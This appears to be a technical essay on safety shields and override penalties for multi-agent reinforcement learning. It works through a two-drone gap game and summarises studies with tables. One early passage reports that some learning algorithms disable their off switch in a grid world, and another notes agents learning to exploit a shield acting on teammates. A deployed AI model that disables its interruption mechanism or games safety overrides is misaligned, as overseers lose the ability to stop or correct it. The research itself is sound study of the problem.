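Safe interruptibility assumes that the reward already describes the task correctly and that interruptions are accidents from outside the task. Rain at the warehouse, for example, has no bearing on whether the boxes matter. But a shield at the gap stays in place and responds to what the drones propose, so a drone that learns how it responds can plan better. B should learn that GO usually fails when A is nearby, and take the detour.

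Langlois and Everitt tested the same four algorithms on both kinds of case. In one small grid world, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to disable it. In the whisky test, where ignoring interference is the mistake, only ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy behaved well, so none of the four behaved well in both. To get both right, the designer has to decide for each case whether to record the executed action or the proposed one.

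For a shield that stays on, the second option looks right, and Daneshmand and colleagues go further by training the policy to imitate the recovery controller. They use only successful recoveries for this, because on one of their three robots 8.7% of takeovers still ended in a fall. Compared with plain PPO, the full method reduced falls during training by factors of 21 to 255, with equal or better final reward. Those results come from single robots in simulation, and they depend on having a working recovery controller.

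Learning from overrides has a drawback in a team, though. Drone A earns 10 for GO because the shield stops B, so A learns to take the gap every time. Like Bob's car, it has learned to profit from a safety measure that acts on another agent. An operator who grounds B for a week of test flights would not want A to learn that the gap is always free. The deletion rule of El Mhamdi and colleagues works as intended for that kind of temporary, state-based intervention.

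The definition requires every joint action to keep occurring, but a working shield never allows (GO, GO), so the drones can't learn the values of the unshielded game this way. Joint-action learners avoid the sampling problem, since their result doesn't depend on how the interruptions are triggered, but the shield still keeps them from finding out what (GO, GO) leads to. The drones would need that information to act as if there were no shield. The designer can supply it another way, for instance as a penalty.

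Agents with memory have a further problem that no choice of training data removes. A recurrent policy carries a summary of what it has seen from step to step, and during an override that summary absorbs the results of actions the policy did not choose. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied this in a simulated drone flying through traffic, where a supervisor sometimes took control temporarily. Collisions became more likely after the drone regained control. Three redesigned networks that received information about the interruption kept more of the relevant traffic information in memory, and the best of them cut these collisions by 74% without doing worse on uninterrupted flights. The experiment had only one learning drone, but in a team where each agent sees only part of the state,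 a teammate's override can also affect an agent's memory through what the agent observes.

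## Whose action should the shield change?

At the gap, the shield can prevent a collision by holding back either drone. The earlier calculations had B always yield. The shield could also toss a coin to decide which drone yields, or remove one drone's GO action before either chooses. All three designs prevent the collision, but the drones learn different behaviour under each, and some designs need far more communication and computing than others.

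### How the tie-break rule changes the payoffs

When B always yields, A learns to go every time. If a coin toss decides who yields when both propose GO, each drone flies in half of those cases and hovers in the other half, so each earns 7 on average.

| Coin-toss shield | B proposes GO | B proposes WAIT |
|---|---|---|
| **A proposes GO** | 7, 7 | 10, 4 |
| **A proposes WAIT** | 4, 10 | 0, 0 |

GO is now strictly dominant for both drones, meaning it gives a higher reward than WAIT whatever the other drone does (7 against 4 if the other goes, and 10 against 0 if it waits). Both learn to propose GO every time, so the shield intervenes in every encounter. For B, GO's advantage over WAIT shrank under the fixed rule as A improved, but now it never falls below 3.

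The coin toss is fairer and leaves the team's total at 14, but it can discourage useful behaviour. Suppose both drones can take the earlier detour worth 6. Under the fixed rule, B earns only 4 from GO once A always goes, so B takes the detour and the drones earn 10 and 6. With the coin toss, each drone earns 7 on average from contesting the gap, so neither takes the detour and the total drops from 16 to 14.

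A per-agent shield cannot see both proposals before it acts, so it has to forbid GO to at least one drone in advance. Suppose it forbids GO to B. A's proposal then has no effect on what B executes. The equilibrium theorem of Wu and colleagues needs this property, which a joint shield lacks. In the version of the game where each drone earns 11 if both wait, the joint shield with the fixed rule left the drones with 10 and 4. With the coin toss, if both drones start by going half the time, GO averages 8.5 and WAIT 7.5, so both drift towards GO and earn 7 each. If B cannot go at all, A earns 10 by going and 11 by waiting, so it waits.

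The table shows what A and B earn once they have learned, starting from even odds.

| Shield | Original payoffs | With a detour worth 6 | With 11 each if both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, B yields | 10, 4 | 10, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Joint, coin toss | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| Per-agent, B may not go | 10, 4 | 10, 6 | 11, 11 |

The per-agent shield looks best here, but it rules out (WAIT, GO), which is safe, so if A develops a fault and hovers at the gap, B can never pass. The team also earns less while both drones are still exploring at random, averaging 7 per encounter under the per-agent shield and 10.5 under the joint one. In the earlier variant where only A knows whether it carries a parcel, B can no longer use the gap on the trips when A doesn't need it.

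With three or more agents, the rule of changing as few actions as possible also decides who yields. Suppose two cars drive along a road, one behind the other, and a third wants to cross in front of both. Stopping the third car changes one action, and letting it through changes two. The third car therefore yields every time, however urgent its trip, and cars learn to travel in groups because the shield gives groups priority.

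### One shield for the whole team

The joint shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, which they call a centralized shield, follows this rule. It leaves safe joint actions unchanged, and when it corrects an unsafe one, it gives a fixed penalty to each agent whose action it changed.

When several repairs tie for changing the fewest agents' actions, the rule does not specify which one to use. How the software builds the shield then determines whose action changes, and a designer who doesn't check may introduce a tie-break rule by accident.

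The larger problem is the size of the joint action and state spaces. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and four have 625. The number of joint states also grows exponentially with the number of agents. On their grid maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a centralized shield for more than two agents.

### One shield for each region

Their factored shields avoid this problem, because each one watches only its own part of the map and whichever agents are in it. In the six-cell corridor, one shield can cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. An agent crossing the border asks to leave one shield and join the other. The algorithm has three phases:

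- **Factorization.** It assigns each agent to the shield for its region. If an agent's proposal would take it across a border, it assigns the agent to both shields and renames the action "leave" in one and "join" in the other.
- **Shielding.** Each shield checks the agents assigned to it and replaces unsafe actions.
- **Coordination.** An agent may cross only if both shields agree. Otherwise it takes a default action, such as staying where it is.

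Suppose the blue agent stays in cell 3 while the orange agent tries to enter that cell from cell 4. The left-hand shield rejects the request to join. The right-hand shield allows orange to leave, but the coordination phase still makes orange stay.

Each shield now handles only the few agents that fit in its region, so the designer can cover a large team by adding shields. However, agents can be delayed at the borders between regions. If one agent is following another, the follower's shield has no information about whether the next region's shield will let the leader in, so it holds the follower back even when both could have moved. The agents' positions on the map determine which one yields, regardless of their tasks.

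ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compared both designs using CQ-learning on the four two-agent maps. An agent earned 100 for reaching its target, and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent. The results are averages over ten training runs of 1,000 episodes each, and the agents still chose 5% of their actions at random during evaluation. Both shields kept collisions at zero on every map.

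| Map (fewest possible steps) | No shield: steps | No shield: reward | No shield: collisions | Centralized: steps | Centralized: reward | Factored: steps | Factored: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR (5) | 8.66 | 89.53 | 0.40 | 7.03 | 93.85 | 7.31 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon (10) | 10.96 | 88.96 | 0.20 | 12.08 | 88.44 | 13.20 | 84.88 |
| MIT (18) | 42.93 | 30.38 | 0.90 | 28.38 | 73.94 | 29.96 | 37.96 |
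| SUNY (10) | 13.97 | 84.78 | 0.30 | 11.97 | 88.44 | 14.02 | 83.77 |

Agents needed more steps with factored shields than with the centralized shield on every map, as the border delays suggest, but never more than about two extra. On the MIT map they also earned about half the reward with factored shields, in nearly the same number of steps. Step penalties can't explain a gap of 36 points, so the agents must have been penalized for something else, such as hitting walls.

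With four agents, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could use only factored shields. They trained MADDPG for 20,000 episodes on two navigation tasks, Cross and Antipodal, in which each agent had its own target. Without a shield, the agents collided about 207 times on Cross and 14,419 times on Antipodal. With factored shields, they never collided. Rewards were similar on Cross, but the unshielded team earned more on Antipodal. The penalty for a collision there was only 1 point, so it may have been worthwhile for the unshielded agents to push through each other.

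### Shields that merge and split

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) attaches shields to groups of agents rather than to regions. At first each agent has its own shield. At every step, the algorithm clusters the agents, for instance by position. Agents that come close to each other get one merged shield that receives all their proposed actions, and the shield splits again when they move apart. This removes the fixed borders and the waiting they cause.

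The algorithm must compute new shields while the agents are running, so it solves the safety game only for the next $k$ steps. A short horizon is enough in a grid world where any agent can stop immediately. Agents with momentum would need a horizon at least as long as their braking time, or the shield could allow a move that makes a crash unavoidable just beyond the horizon. Xiao and colleagues also let the system learn a model of the environment early in training, which weakens the guarantee from certainty to high probability.

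In a shorter paper, *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) ran four agents on each of four maps. Factored and dynamic shields both prevented all collisions. Agents with dynamic shields earned more reward and needed fewer steps than agents with factored shields, and eventually needed about as few steps as unshielded agents.

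If all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single centralized shield, which requires just as much computation as one built that way from the start. Within any merged group, one agent's proposal can again determine another's executed action, so two drones that meet at a gap have the same incentives as before.

### Shields that need no communication

Centralized, factored and dynamic shields all have to collect the agents' proposed actions before anyone acts. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes this requirement by splitting a centralized shield into one shield per agent that works without communication. The agents all observe the same safety-relevant information, such as their relative positions.

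The individual shields must be what Melcer and colleagues call Cartesian and unambiguous. Shields are Cartesian if every combination of individually allowed actions is safe. They are unambiguous if each shield can update its own memory without knowing what the other agents did.

For each state, the algorithm picks one safe joint action and allows each agent to take its part of that action. It then tries to add further actions for each agent in turn, one at a time. It accepts an action only if every new combination is safe and leaves each shield's memory clear.

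At the gap, the algorithm might start from (WAIT, WAIT) and consider allowing A to GO. This adds only (GO, WAIT), which is safe, so the algorithm allows it. Allowing B to GO would add (WAIT, GO), which is safe, and (GO, GO), which isn't, so the algorithm rejects it. A can now go or wait, and B can only wait. If the algorithm had considered B first, B would have received the right of way. Wherever the agents compete for space, the one with lower priority has to accommodate anything the other might do, though the algorithm always leaves it at least one safe action. *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* (Melcer, 2025) compares this to a stop sign, where drivers follow a priority order they all knew beforehand. The algorithm can also shuffle the order from state to state, so one agent doesn't always come first.

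These shields also remove the bias that arose when B stored executed actions. B's shield ignores what A proposes, so its overrides don't depend on A's choice. If A goes 90% of the time, B earns 3.6 on average from executing WAIT, whether B proposed it or the shield imposed it.

Melcer and colleagues tested the method on the same four maps with independent Q-learning. The centralized shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions per shield state, and the decentralized shield allowed 22.07. But these averages cover every shield state, including those in which the agents are too far apart to collide. Where the agents compete, the loss of safe joint actions can be much larger. At the gap, for example, the decentralized shield removes one of the three.

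Neither shield allowed a collision. Across four maps with fixed and random starting positions, the differences in return were mostly small, and neither shield consistently produced better policies. On the SUNY map, for example, the decentralized shield had a higher return from fixed starts (86.6 against 83.3) but a lower one from random starts (73.1 against 78.1).

In another test, two agents with momentum had to travel together without colliding or drifting apart, and saw only their relative positions. They earned higher returns with the decentralized shield than with the centralized one, even though the decentralized shield is more restrictive. The returns were 82.8 against 70.9 from fixed starts and 80.5 against 70.8 from random ones. Melcer and colleagues don't explain why. A teammate whose shield can't react to the other agent's proposed actions is more predictable, which may have helped.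 Without a shield, the agents broke the safety rule about 116 times in 100 test episodes from random starts.

The method must start from a centralized shield, so the limit on team size still applies. The two-agent shield for the grid maps had 71,130 states before the researchers removed duplicate and unreachable states. They warn that several early versions of their environment models contained "subtle but serious bugs".

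### Letting agents rely on each other's promises

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) open *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with an example that has the same structure as the gap. Each of two agents chooses 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. Worst-case shields would forbid both agents from choosing 1, just as they kept both drones waiting, so the team couldn't choose (1, 0) even if that were best. But if agent 2 is required to always choose 0, agent 1's shield can allow 1.

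Adalat and colleagues call a set of obligations, one for each agent, a contract. In one of their benchmarks, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to a goal. The safety rule requires that the runner always have a way back until the team reaches the goal. A worst-case shield has to keep the runner out because a door-holder might step off its plate. If a contract requires both holders to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the shield can let the runner through.

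The agents' obligations can depend on each other, and circular reasoning about them could prove something false. According to Adalat and colleagues, the earlier *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) avoids this by putting the agents in a fixed order and letting each rely only on guarantees from agents before it. Adalat and colleagues instead check the whole contract at once. Their algorithm starts with all the states in which no agent has broken an obligation, then repeatedly removes any state where no set of individual action lists keeps every possible outcome inside the remaining states. If the starting state remains at the end, the contract is certified, and the shields need no messages while the agents act.

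Several contracts may pass, and the system chooses among them by reward. It trains the agents for a block of episodes under one contract, records the team's return and tries the next. Once it has tried them all, it picks the contract $C$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_C + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log(1 + N)}{N_C}},$$

where $\hat\mu_C$ is the average return under $C$, $N_C$ counts the blocks spent on it, $N$ is the total count (or 1 if that is larger), and $\beta$ sets how strongly the system favours contracts it has tried less often. Older blocks count for less in all of these, because the agents keep learning. The contract can change only between episodes, and every contract in the list is already certified, so the search never puts safety at risk.

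At the gap, the list would contain "B always waits" and "A always waits". With the original payoffs, both give a total of 14. If B's flight earned more than A's, the system would tend to give B the right of way, while a fixed rule or a coin toss would not reflect the difference.

Adalat and colleagues prove that the best return under the certified contracts equals the best safe return, provided that one contract in the list permits an optimal policy. Each contract discards many safe joint actions, but this need not lower the best return. When agents see the full state and share a goal, some optimal policy picks a single joint action in each state, and a shield can always allow one joint action without allowing any unsafe combination. The theorem doesn't help when agents have private information, as in the parcel example, and it doesn't guarantee that learners will find the best policy.

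The experiments covered six benchmarks, with three training runs of a million steps per setting. In a warehouse task, a routing task and the pressure-plate task, no worst-case set of shields could enforce the safety rule. Where such shields existed, contracts raised the team's reward towards that of a shielded team under central control. The search certified between 1 and 390 contracts per task, out of at most 12,001 candidates. It certified only one for the pressure-plate task, so that result tests the contract but not the method of choosing among contracts.

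They also found that a stricter contract can make a good policy easier to learn, because it settles in advance who does what. The number of joint actions a shield allows, which Melcer and colleagues counted, therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a team will learn under it.

### When agents see different things

An agent with a limited view may not know which state it is in or what its teammates believe. In Melcer's example, agent 1 can't tell state A from state C, and if the state is A, agent 2 can't tell A from B. Agent 1 knows that the state isn't B, but it still has to work out what it would do in B, because agent 2 must allow for that possibility. Melcer avoids this chain of reasoning by writing the requirements for all agents and observations as a single logical formula and using a standard solver to look for lists of actions that satisfy it. Such lists do not exist for every environment.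 Letting agents use a short history of observations can help, but the computing time may grow exponentially with the length of that history.

In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) give each agent's shield a memory of which situations are still possible. They tested agents that moved at random on a small grid with obstacles and had targets to reach. They compared a conservative shield, which often keeps agents where they are, with the most permissive one their method can produce. Neither shield allowed a collision. The table shows how often all agents reached their targets on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles. A shield fails when it can't offer an agent any action that is certain to be safe, which never happened with the conservative shield.

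| Agents | View radius | Arrived: no shield | Arrived: conservative shield | Arrived: permissive shield | Permissive shield failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 27.3% | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 27.3% | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 cells | 27.3% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 3.1% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 3.1% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Seeing one or two cells makes a large difference, and adding a third agent makes the problem much harder. A failure in these tests does not mean a collision, but a real drone in that position would still have to act.

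On a 3-by-3 grid with two agents, Q-learners trained under the conservative shield did only slightly better than agents moving at random under the same shield, because they had so few moves to choose from.

### Three drones at once

Most of these shields deal with pairs of agents or small groups on a grid. In open air, a drone may have to avoid several others at once, and the manoeuvre that avoids one can bring it closer to another.

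Suppose the safety rule requires drones to stay at least 2 metres apart. Drone A is on course to pass 1.2 metres to the left of drone C, and drone B 1.2 metres to its right. Each drone can shift sideways by at most 0.5 metres in time. If only A and C were there, both would move apart and pass at 2.2 metres, and the same is true of B and C. But C can't move away from both A and B. If it stays in the middle, each of them passes at 1.7 metres, and if it moves, one of them passes closer still. Control engineers use the term "leaky corner" for a region like this, where each pair could stay safe by itself but the three together can't.

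Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, point out that checking every possible group of drones in advance takes too much computation. Airliners' collision-avoidance systems get round the problem by assuming that no more than two aircraft are ever in the same conflict, and rely on earlier planning to keep it that way. Choi and colleagues look for something similar in dense drone traffic, where nobody can plan every flight in advance. Their system has three layers:

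- A learned policy proposes each drone's action. Training encourages it to stay out of the range within which conflicts between three or more drones can arise.
- If other drones do come close, a second module picks the neighbour that needs the most urgent response.
- A safety filter then adjusts the drone's action to avoid that neighbour. It relies on a calculation, made in advance, of how far apart two drones can stay if both steer away as well as they can.

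So the filter handles only one pair at a time, and the learned policy has to keep a third drone from interfering. This reduces the risk of a leaky corner but doesn't eliminate it.

The filter runs during training, and a strict filter can prevent the drones from exploring enough to learn a good policy. Choi and colleagues therefore use a curriculum, which changes how the filter applies as training proceeds, to balance safety against exploration. They don't directly penalize safety violations, because they found that such penalties tend to make policies too cautious. The policy builds on InforMARL, an earlier method that uses a neural network to share information between nearby agents. Each drone acts on what it observes within a limited range.

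They tested the system on Crazyflie drones, which are small research quadcopters, and in simulations of crowded air-taxi traffic. They report significantly fewer conflicts than with baselines that lack the layers, with little increase in travel time or distance.

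## Should an overridden agent be penalised?

The joint shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues penalises the agents it overrides. The drones' shield doesn't, so B can keep proposing GO and rely on the shield to stop it. A penalty would give B a reason to propose WAIT itself. How well that works depends on the penalty's form and size and, in a team, on which agents receive it.

### Forms of penalty

Let $r^i$ be the reward agent $i$ receives for the executed joint action. Designers train agents on four versions of it:

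- no penalty: $r^i$;
- a constant override penalty: $r^i - c$ on steps where the shield changes the agent's action;
- a proportional override penalty: $r^i - \alpha \lVert a^i - \bar a^i \rVert^2$, which grows with the size of the correction;
- a violation penalty: $r^i - \beta$ on steps where the agent breaks the safety rule.

A violation penalty can only teach agents that train without a shield, or with one that sometimes fails. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) points out that an override reveals an unsafe proposed action before it causes a violation, and that the size of the override indicates how unsafe the action was.

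A constant penalty ignores the size of the correction. Under a speed limit of 1, a drone receives the same penalty for proposing 3 as for proposing 1.1, so the penalty doesn't push the policy back towards the limit, as a proportional one would. Markgraf and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents with proportional penalties often outperformed those with constant penalties or none. At the gap there are only two actions, so every correction has the same size and a constant penalty is enough.

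In a team, it also matters whether the designer squares the size of the correction. Suppose the two drones' speeds $a$ and $b$ may add up to at most 1, and each drone's reward equals its executed speed. The shield cuts both proposals by the same amount, $(a + b - 1)/2$. If A proposes a little more, it speeds up by half the increase and B slows down by the same amount, while a squared penalty lowers A's reward by $\alpha(a + b - 1)/2$ times the increase. These effects on A's reward balance when the proposals exceed the limit by $1/\alpha$ in total. With $\alpha = 1$, both drones might propose 1 and fly at 0.5, and with $\alpha = 10$ they might propose 0.55. The shield must keep correcting them, because each still gains a little by proposing too much. A single drone under a speed limit gains nothing that way, so the same penalty brings its proposal down to the limit.

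If the penalty isn't squared, a weight above 1 stops both drones at the limit, and a weight below 1 doesn't restrain them. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this unsquared form for a single learner with a weight of 1, which would be the borderline for these two drones. It stores the proposed action for training the policy and the executed action for training a model of the environment.

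A penalty can also cover the steps that led up to an intervention. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a person sometimes takes over from a robot that is learning to manipulate objects. Each of the steps just before a takeover receives a penalty, which is smaller for earlier steps because they are less certain to have contributed. Only the first few takeovers in an episode lead to penalties, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for completing the task.

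### Why a penalty need not lower the best safe return

Suppose there is one learner, and the shield would accept any of its own replacement actions. Then for every policy $\pi$ there is another policy that directly proposes whatever the shield would have executed. It produces the same actions and rewards without ever being penalised, so the best return the learner can reach is the same for any size of penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues similarly argue that an optimal policy never proposes an action that triggers a correction. They add that in practice the penalty's weight does affect the trained policy, and that the trained policy is not guaranteed to propose only safe actions.

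Separate learners in a team can't always make this substitution, because B doesn't know what A will propose. When only A knows whether it carries a parcel, the team does best if B always proposes GO, but B is then penalised whenever A carries one. If A carries a parcel half the time, B averages $7 - c/2$ for proposing GO and 2 for proposing WAIT, so a penalty $c$ above 10 makes B stay out of the gap even when A leaves it free.

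If the drones have no private information, they can avoid the penalty without losing any reward, for instance if A proposes GO and B proposes WAIT. But the penalty can still change which outcome they learn. In the version where each drone earns 11 if both wait, the shield with the fixed tie-break rule trapped the drones at 10 and 4. WAIT was better for B by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that A proposes GO, and this advantage shrank to zero as A learned to go every time. A penalty of $c$ for each override changes B's advantage from waiting to $1 - p + cp$. With $c = 1$ it is always 1, so B learns to wait. Once B proposes GO less than one time in seven, A also earns more by waiting, and both drones end up with 11.

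### Penalty weights on a quadrotor

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested proportional penalties on a Crazyflie drone, first in simulation and then in real flights. The drone learned with PPO to follow a figure-eight path and earned a reward of up to 1 per step for staying close to it. The allowed area was 5% smaller than the path, so the drone couldn't follow the path exactly without leaving the area. The safety filter predicted the drone's motion over the next steps. If a command would leave the drone no safe way to continue, the filter changed it as little as possible to keep the drone safe.

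Some drones trained without the filter and received a violation penalty $\beta$. The others trained with the filter, received a penalty of $\alpha$ times the squared correction, and started every episode from a state the filter could keep safe. The filter was on for all drones in the final tests. The table gives averages over five training runs per setting. "Command change" measures how abruptly the rotor commands vary. It is high when a policy chatters against its filter.

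| Training | Penalty weight | Return (maximum 250) | Command change | Training steps that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | β = 0 | 200.2 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter | β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| No filter | β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter | β = 1 | 199.1 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filter | α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter | α = 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter | α = 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
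| Filter | α = 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Heavier penalties of either kind made the flight smoother. They had little effect on return, and most of the differences are well within the noise, with standard deviations of about 14. Return does dip at both of the heaviest weights, although in theory a penalty on corrections need not reduce it. A likely reason is that the best safe flight runs along the edge of the allowed area. A policy that still varies its commands at random will sometimes cross that edge, and a heavy penalty teaches it to stay farther away.

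The penalty's effect can't be separated from the filter's in this table, because every filtered drone was penalised. In another comparison, with each training change switched on and off, the correction penalty at $\alpha = 1$ raised the return and reduced chattering.

The filtered drones also needed less training. The fastest filtered drone reached 80% of its final return seven times sooner than the fastest unfiltered one, and passed a return of 200 with 1.8 times fewer steps. But each filtered training step took about five times as long to compute, which offsets part of this advantage in a simulator that needs little compute. In the more detailed simulator used to prepare for the real flights, unfiltered steps were only 13% faster.

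On the real drone, with five flights per setting and a maximum return of 375, training without a filter or penalty gave a return of 263.5. A violation penalty of 1 without the filter gave 311.7, and the filter with $\alpha = 1$ gave 316.1. The filtered drone changed its commands about 40% more abruptly than the one trained with the violation penalty. On this task the violation penalty worked almost as well as the filter, as long as the designer could accept violations in training.

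*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance...* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested a constant penalty for interventions and found mixed results. The study trained ten agents per setting on a pendulum task and two versions of a spacecraft-docking task. In docking, success earned a reward of 1 and each intervention subtracted 0.001 from the reward. The results here are for PPO agents tested with the filter on, which handed control to a backup controller when necessary.

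| Task | Success without penalty | Success with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | 92% | 73% |
| Docking in three dimensions | 50% | 89% |

The same tiny penalty helped in one docking task and seems to have hurt in the other. Hamilton and colleagues recommend the penalty whenever training has to be safe, but they judged the methods by how well agents performed without the filter. They left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

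### Penalising every blocked action

A shield that removes unsafe actions in advance can also send the learner a negative signal about them. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) calls this an informed shield. Whenever it blocks actions, the learner also updates its Q-value for each of them with a reward of −100, so it learns that they are bad without ever trying them.

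The test used a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by cutting off the other snake. A deep Q-learning agent controlled one snake, and a pretrained agent controlled the other. The shield looked a few moves ahead and blocked a move if the risk of a collision exceeded a threshold, set at either 1% or 50%.

In one experiment, the rewards encouraged the agent to take risks, with 100 for a win, −100 for a loss and 10 for an apple. After training, each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 games with the 1% shield.

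| Training | Without shield: average reward | Without shield: wins | With shield: average reward | With shield: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.1 | 870 | 96.0 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty | 39.1 | 698 | 93.3 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% | 60.3 | 776 | 97.5 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% | 45.1 | 741 | 96.9 | 925 |

With the shield on, the penalties made almost no difference. Differences of up to 19 wins in 1,000 games could easily be due to chance. With the shield off, the penalised agents won more often than the agent trained with the shield but without penalties, and less often than the agent that learned from its own collisions.

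Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is a problem of timing. An unshielded agent loses 100 when it crashes. The informed shield penalises a move that could lead to a crash several moves later, which may make it harder for the agent to work out what the danger is. The size of the penalty may also be a problem. The agent loses 100 for a blocked move whether the risk of a collision is 2% or 100%, which overstates the danger of some moves, and it loses nothing for a move with a 40% risk under the 50% shield. A penalty proportional to the risk would avoid both errors, but Könighofer and colleagues didn't test one.

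### When the cost is too high

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested whether penalties alone would stop collisions by raising the collision penalty for unshielded agents on their four grid maps. Independent Q-learners never became reliably collision-free, and they took more steps to reach their targets as the penalty rose. On the MIT and SUNY maps, some learned to avoid collisions by giving up on reaching their targets. This was a clear loss on the MIT map, where at the usual penalty these learners already avoided collisions and took about 21 steps, close to the minimum. CQ-learning did better. Its collisions fell quickly at fairly low penalties but didn't reach zero.

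The gap example suggests how this can happen. Suppose there is no shield and each drone receives a penalty of $K$ for a collision. GO is better than WAIT for A only if B goes with probability below $10/(14 + K)$. If B acts at random 5% of the time, it goes in 2.5% of encounters even when it has learned to yield. If $K$ is above 386, A therefore waits. B waits for the same reason, so neither ever uses the gap. Early in training, when the drones might act at random half the time, a $K$ above 26 is enough.

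In this test the penalty had to prevent collisions by itself, so the designers would want to keep raising it. With a shield, the penalty only has to discourage overrides and can be much smaller.

### Who should pay?

If only the overridden agent pays, as in the rule of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, the fixed tie-break rule makes B pay every time. If A proposes GO with probability $p$, B's average reward for GO falls from $10 - 6p$ to $10 - (6 + c)p$, while WAIT still earns $4p$. B therefore does better by waiting once

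$$p > \frac{10}{10 + c}.$$

With their corridor's penalty of 1, B switches to proposing WAIT when A goes more than 91% of the time. With the earlier 5% of random actions, $p$ settles at 97.5%, and any penalty above about 0.26 makes B propose WAIT. Overrides then drop from about 95% of encounters to about 2%. B now chooses to yield, but the executed actions barely change because B was already hovering.

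The designer could instead penalise both drones whenever their proposals clash. This happens automatically in a team with one shared reward, where any penalty reduces everyone's reward. With separate rewards, A's average for GO becomes $10 - cq$, where $q$ is the probability that B proposes GO, and WAIT earns $4q$. A now does better by waiting if $q > 10/(4 + c)$. If B always proposes GO, this requires a penalty above 6. A can then learn to wait even though the shield has never changed its action. With such a penalty, there are two stable outcomes without overrides, in which either drone flies while the other waits, so the tie-break rule alone no longer decides who gets the gap.

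Penalising A also lets it learn again how often B tries to go, because A's reward for GO now depends on $q$. If the designer penalises A by 110 and B by 104 for a clash, both receive −100, the same reward as in a collision. The drones then learn from the payoffs of the unshielded game without ever colliding. If the designer penalises only B, only B learns from these payoffs.

With a coin toss, each drone pays for half the clashes, so GO averages $7 - c/2$ against a drone that always goes, and WAIT earns 4. The penalty has to exceed 6 before it changes anything. Beyond that, there are again two equilibria without overrides, in which one drone always goes and the other always waits. There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each drone proposes GO with probability

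$$q = \frac{10}{7 + c/2}.$$

The table shows what happens in the symmetric equilibrium.

| Penalty | Each proposes GO | Encounters with an override | Encounters in which nobody flies | Team's average reward, before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or less | 100% | 100% | 0% | 14 |
| 10 | 83% | 69% | 3% | 13.6 |
| 30 | 45% | 21% | 30% | 9.8 |
| 100 | 18% | 3% | 68% | 4.5 |

An override penalty as large as the reward for flying through the gap still leaves overrides in 69% of encounters. A much larger penalty removes most of them, but then both drones often wait and neither uses the gap.

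Under the replicator equation, two drones with separate policies move away from this equilibrium as soon as one goes slightly more often than the other, and they settle into fixed roles. But designers often train one policy and copy it to every agent. If both drones run the same policy and see the same thing from opposite sides, they go with the same probability, and training takes them to the symmetric equilibrium. In that case, letting the drones tell their roles apart, for example by giving each a different number, would be a better remedy than a larger penalty.

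A moderate penalty can still improve the outcome. With the coin toss, neither drone took the detour, which was worth 6. A penalty above 2 makes contesting the gap worth less than 6, so one drone takes the detour and the team's total rises from 14 to 16.

### Charging for what an agent could have avoided

Instead of charging whoever the shield happened to change, a designer could ask whether the override would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Let $O(s, a)$ be the number of agents the shield overrides when the team proposes $a$ in state $s$. Agent $i$ then pays

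$$c\,\big[\,O(s, a^i, a^{-i}) - O(s, b^i, a^{-i})\,\big],$$

where $b^i$ is a default action such as WAIT. This is the idea behind difference rewards and COMA, a training method for teams. Both, as *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains, estimate an agent's contribution by replacing its action while the others' behaviour stays fixed.

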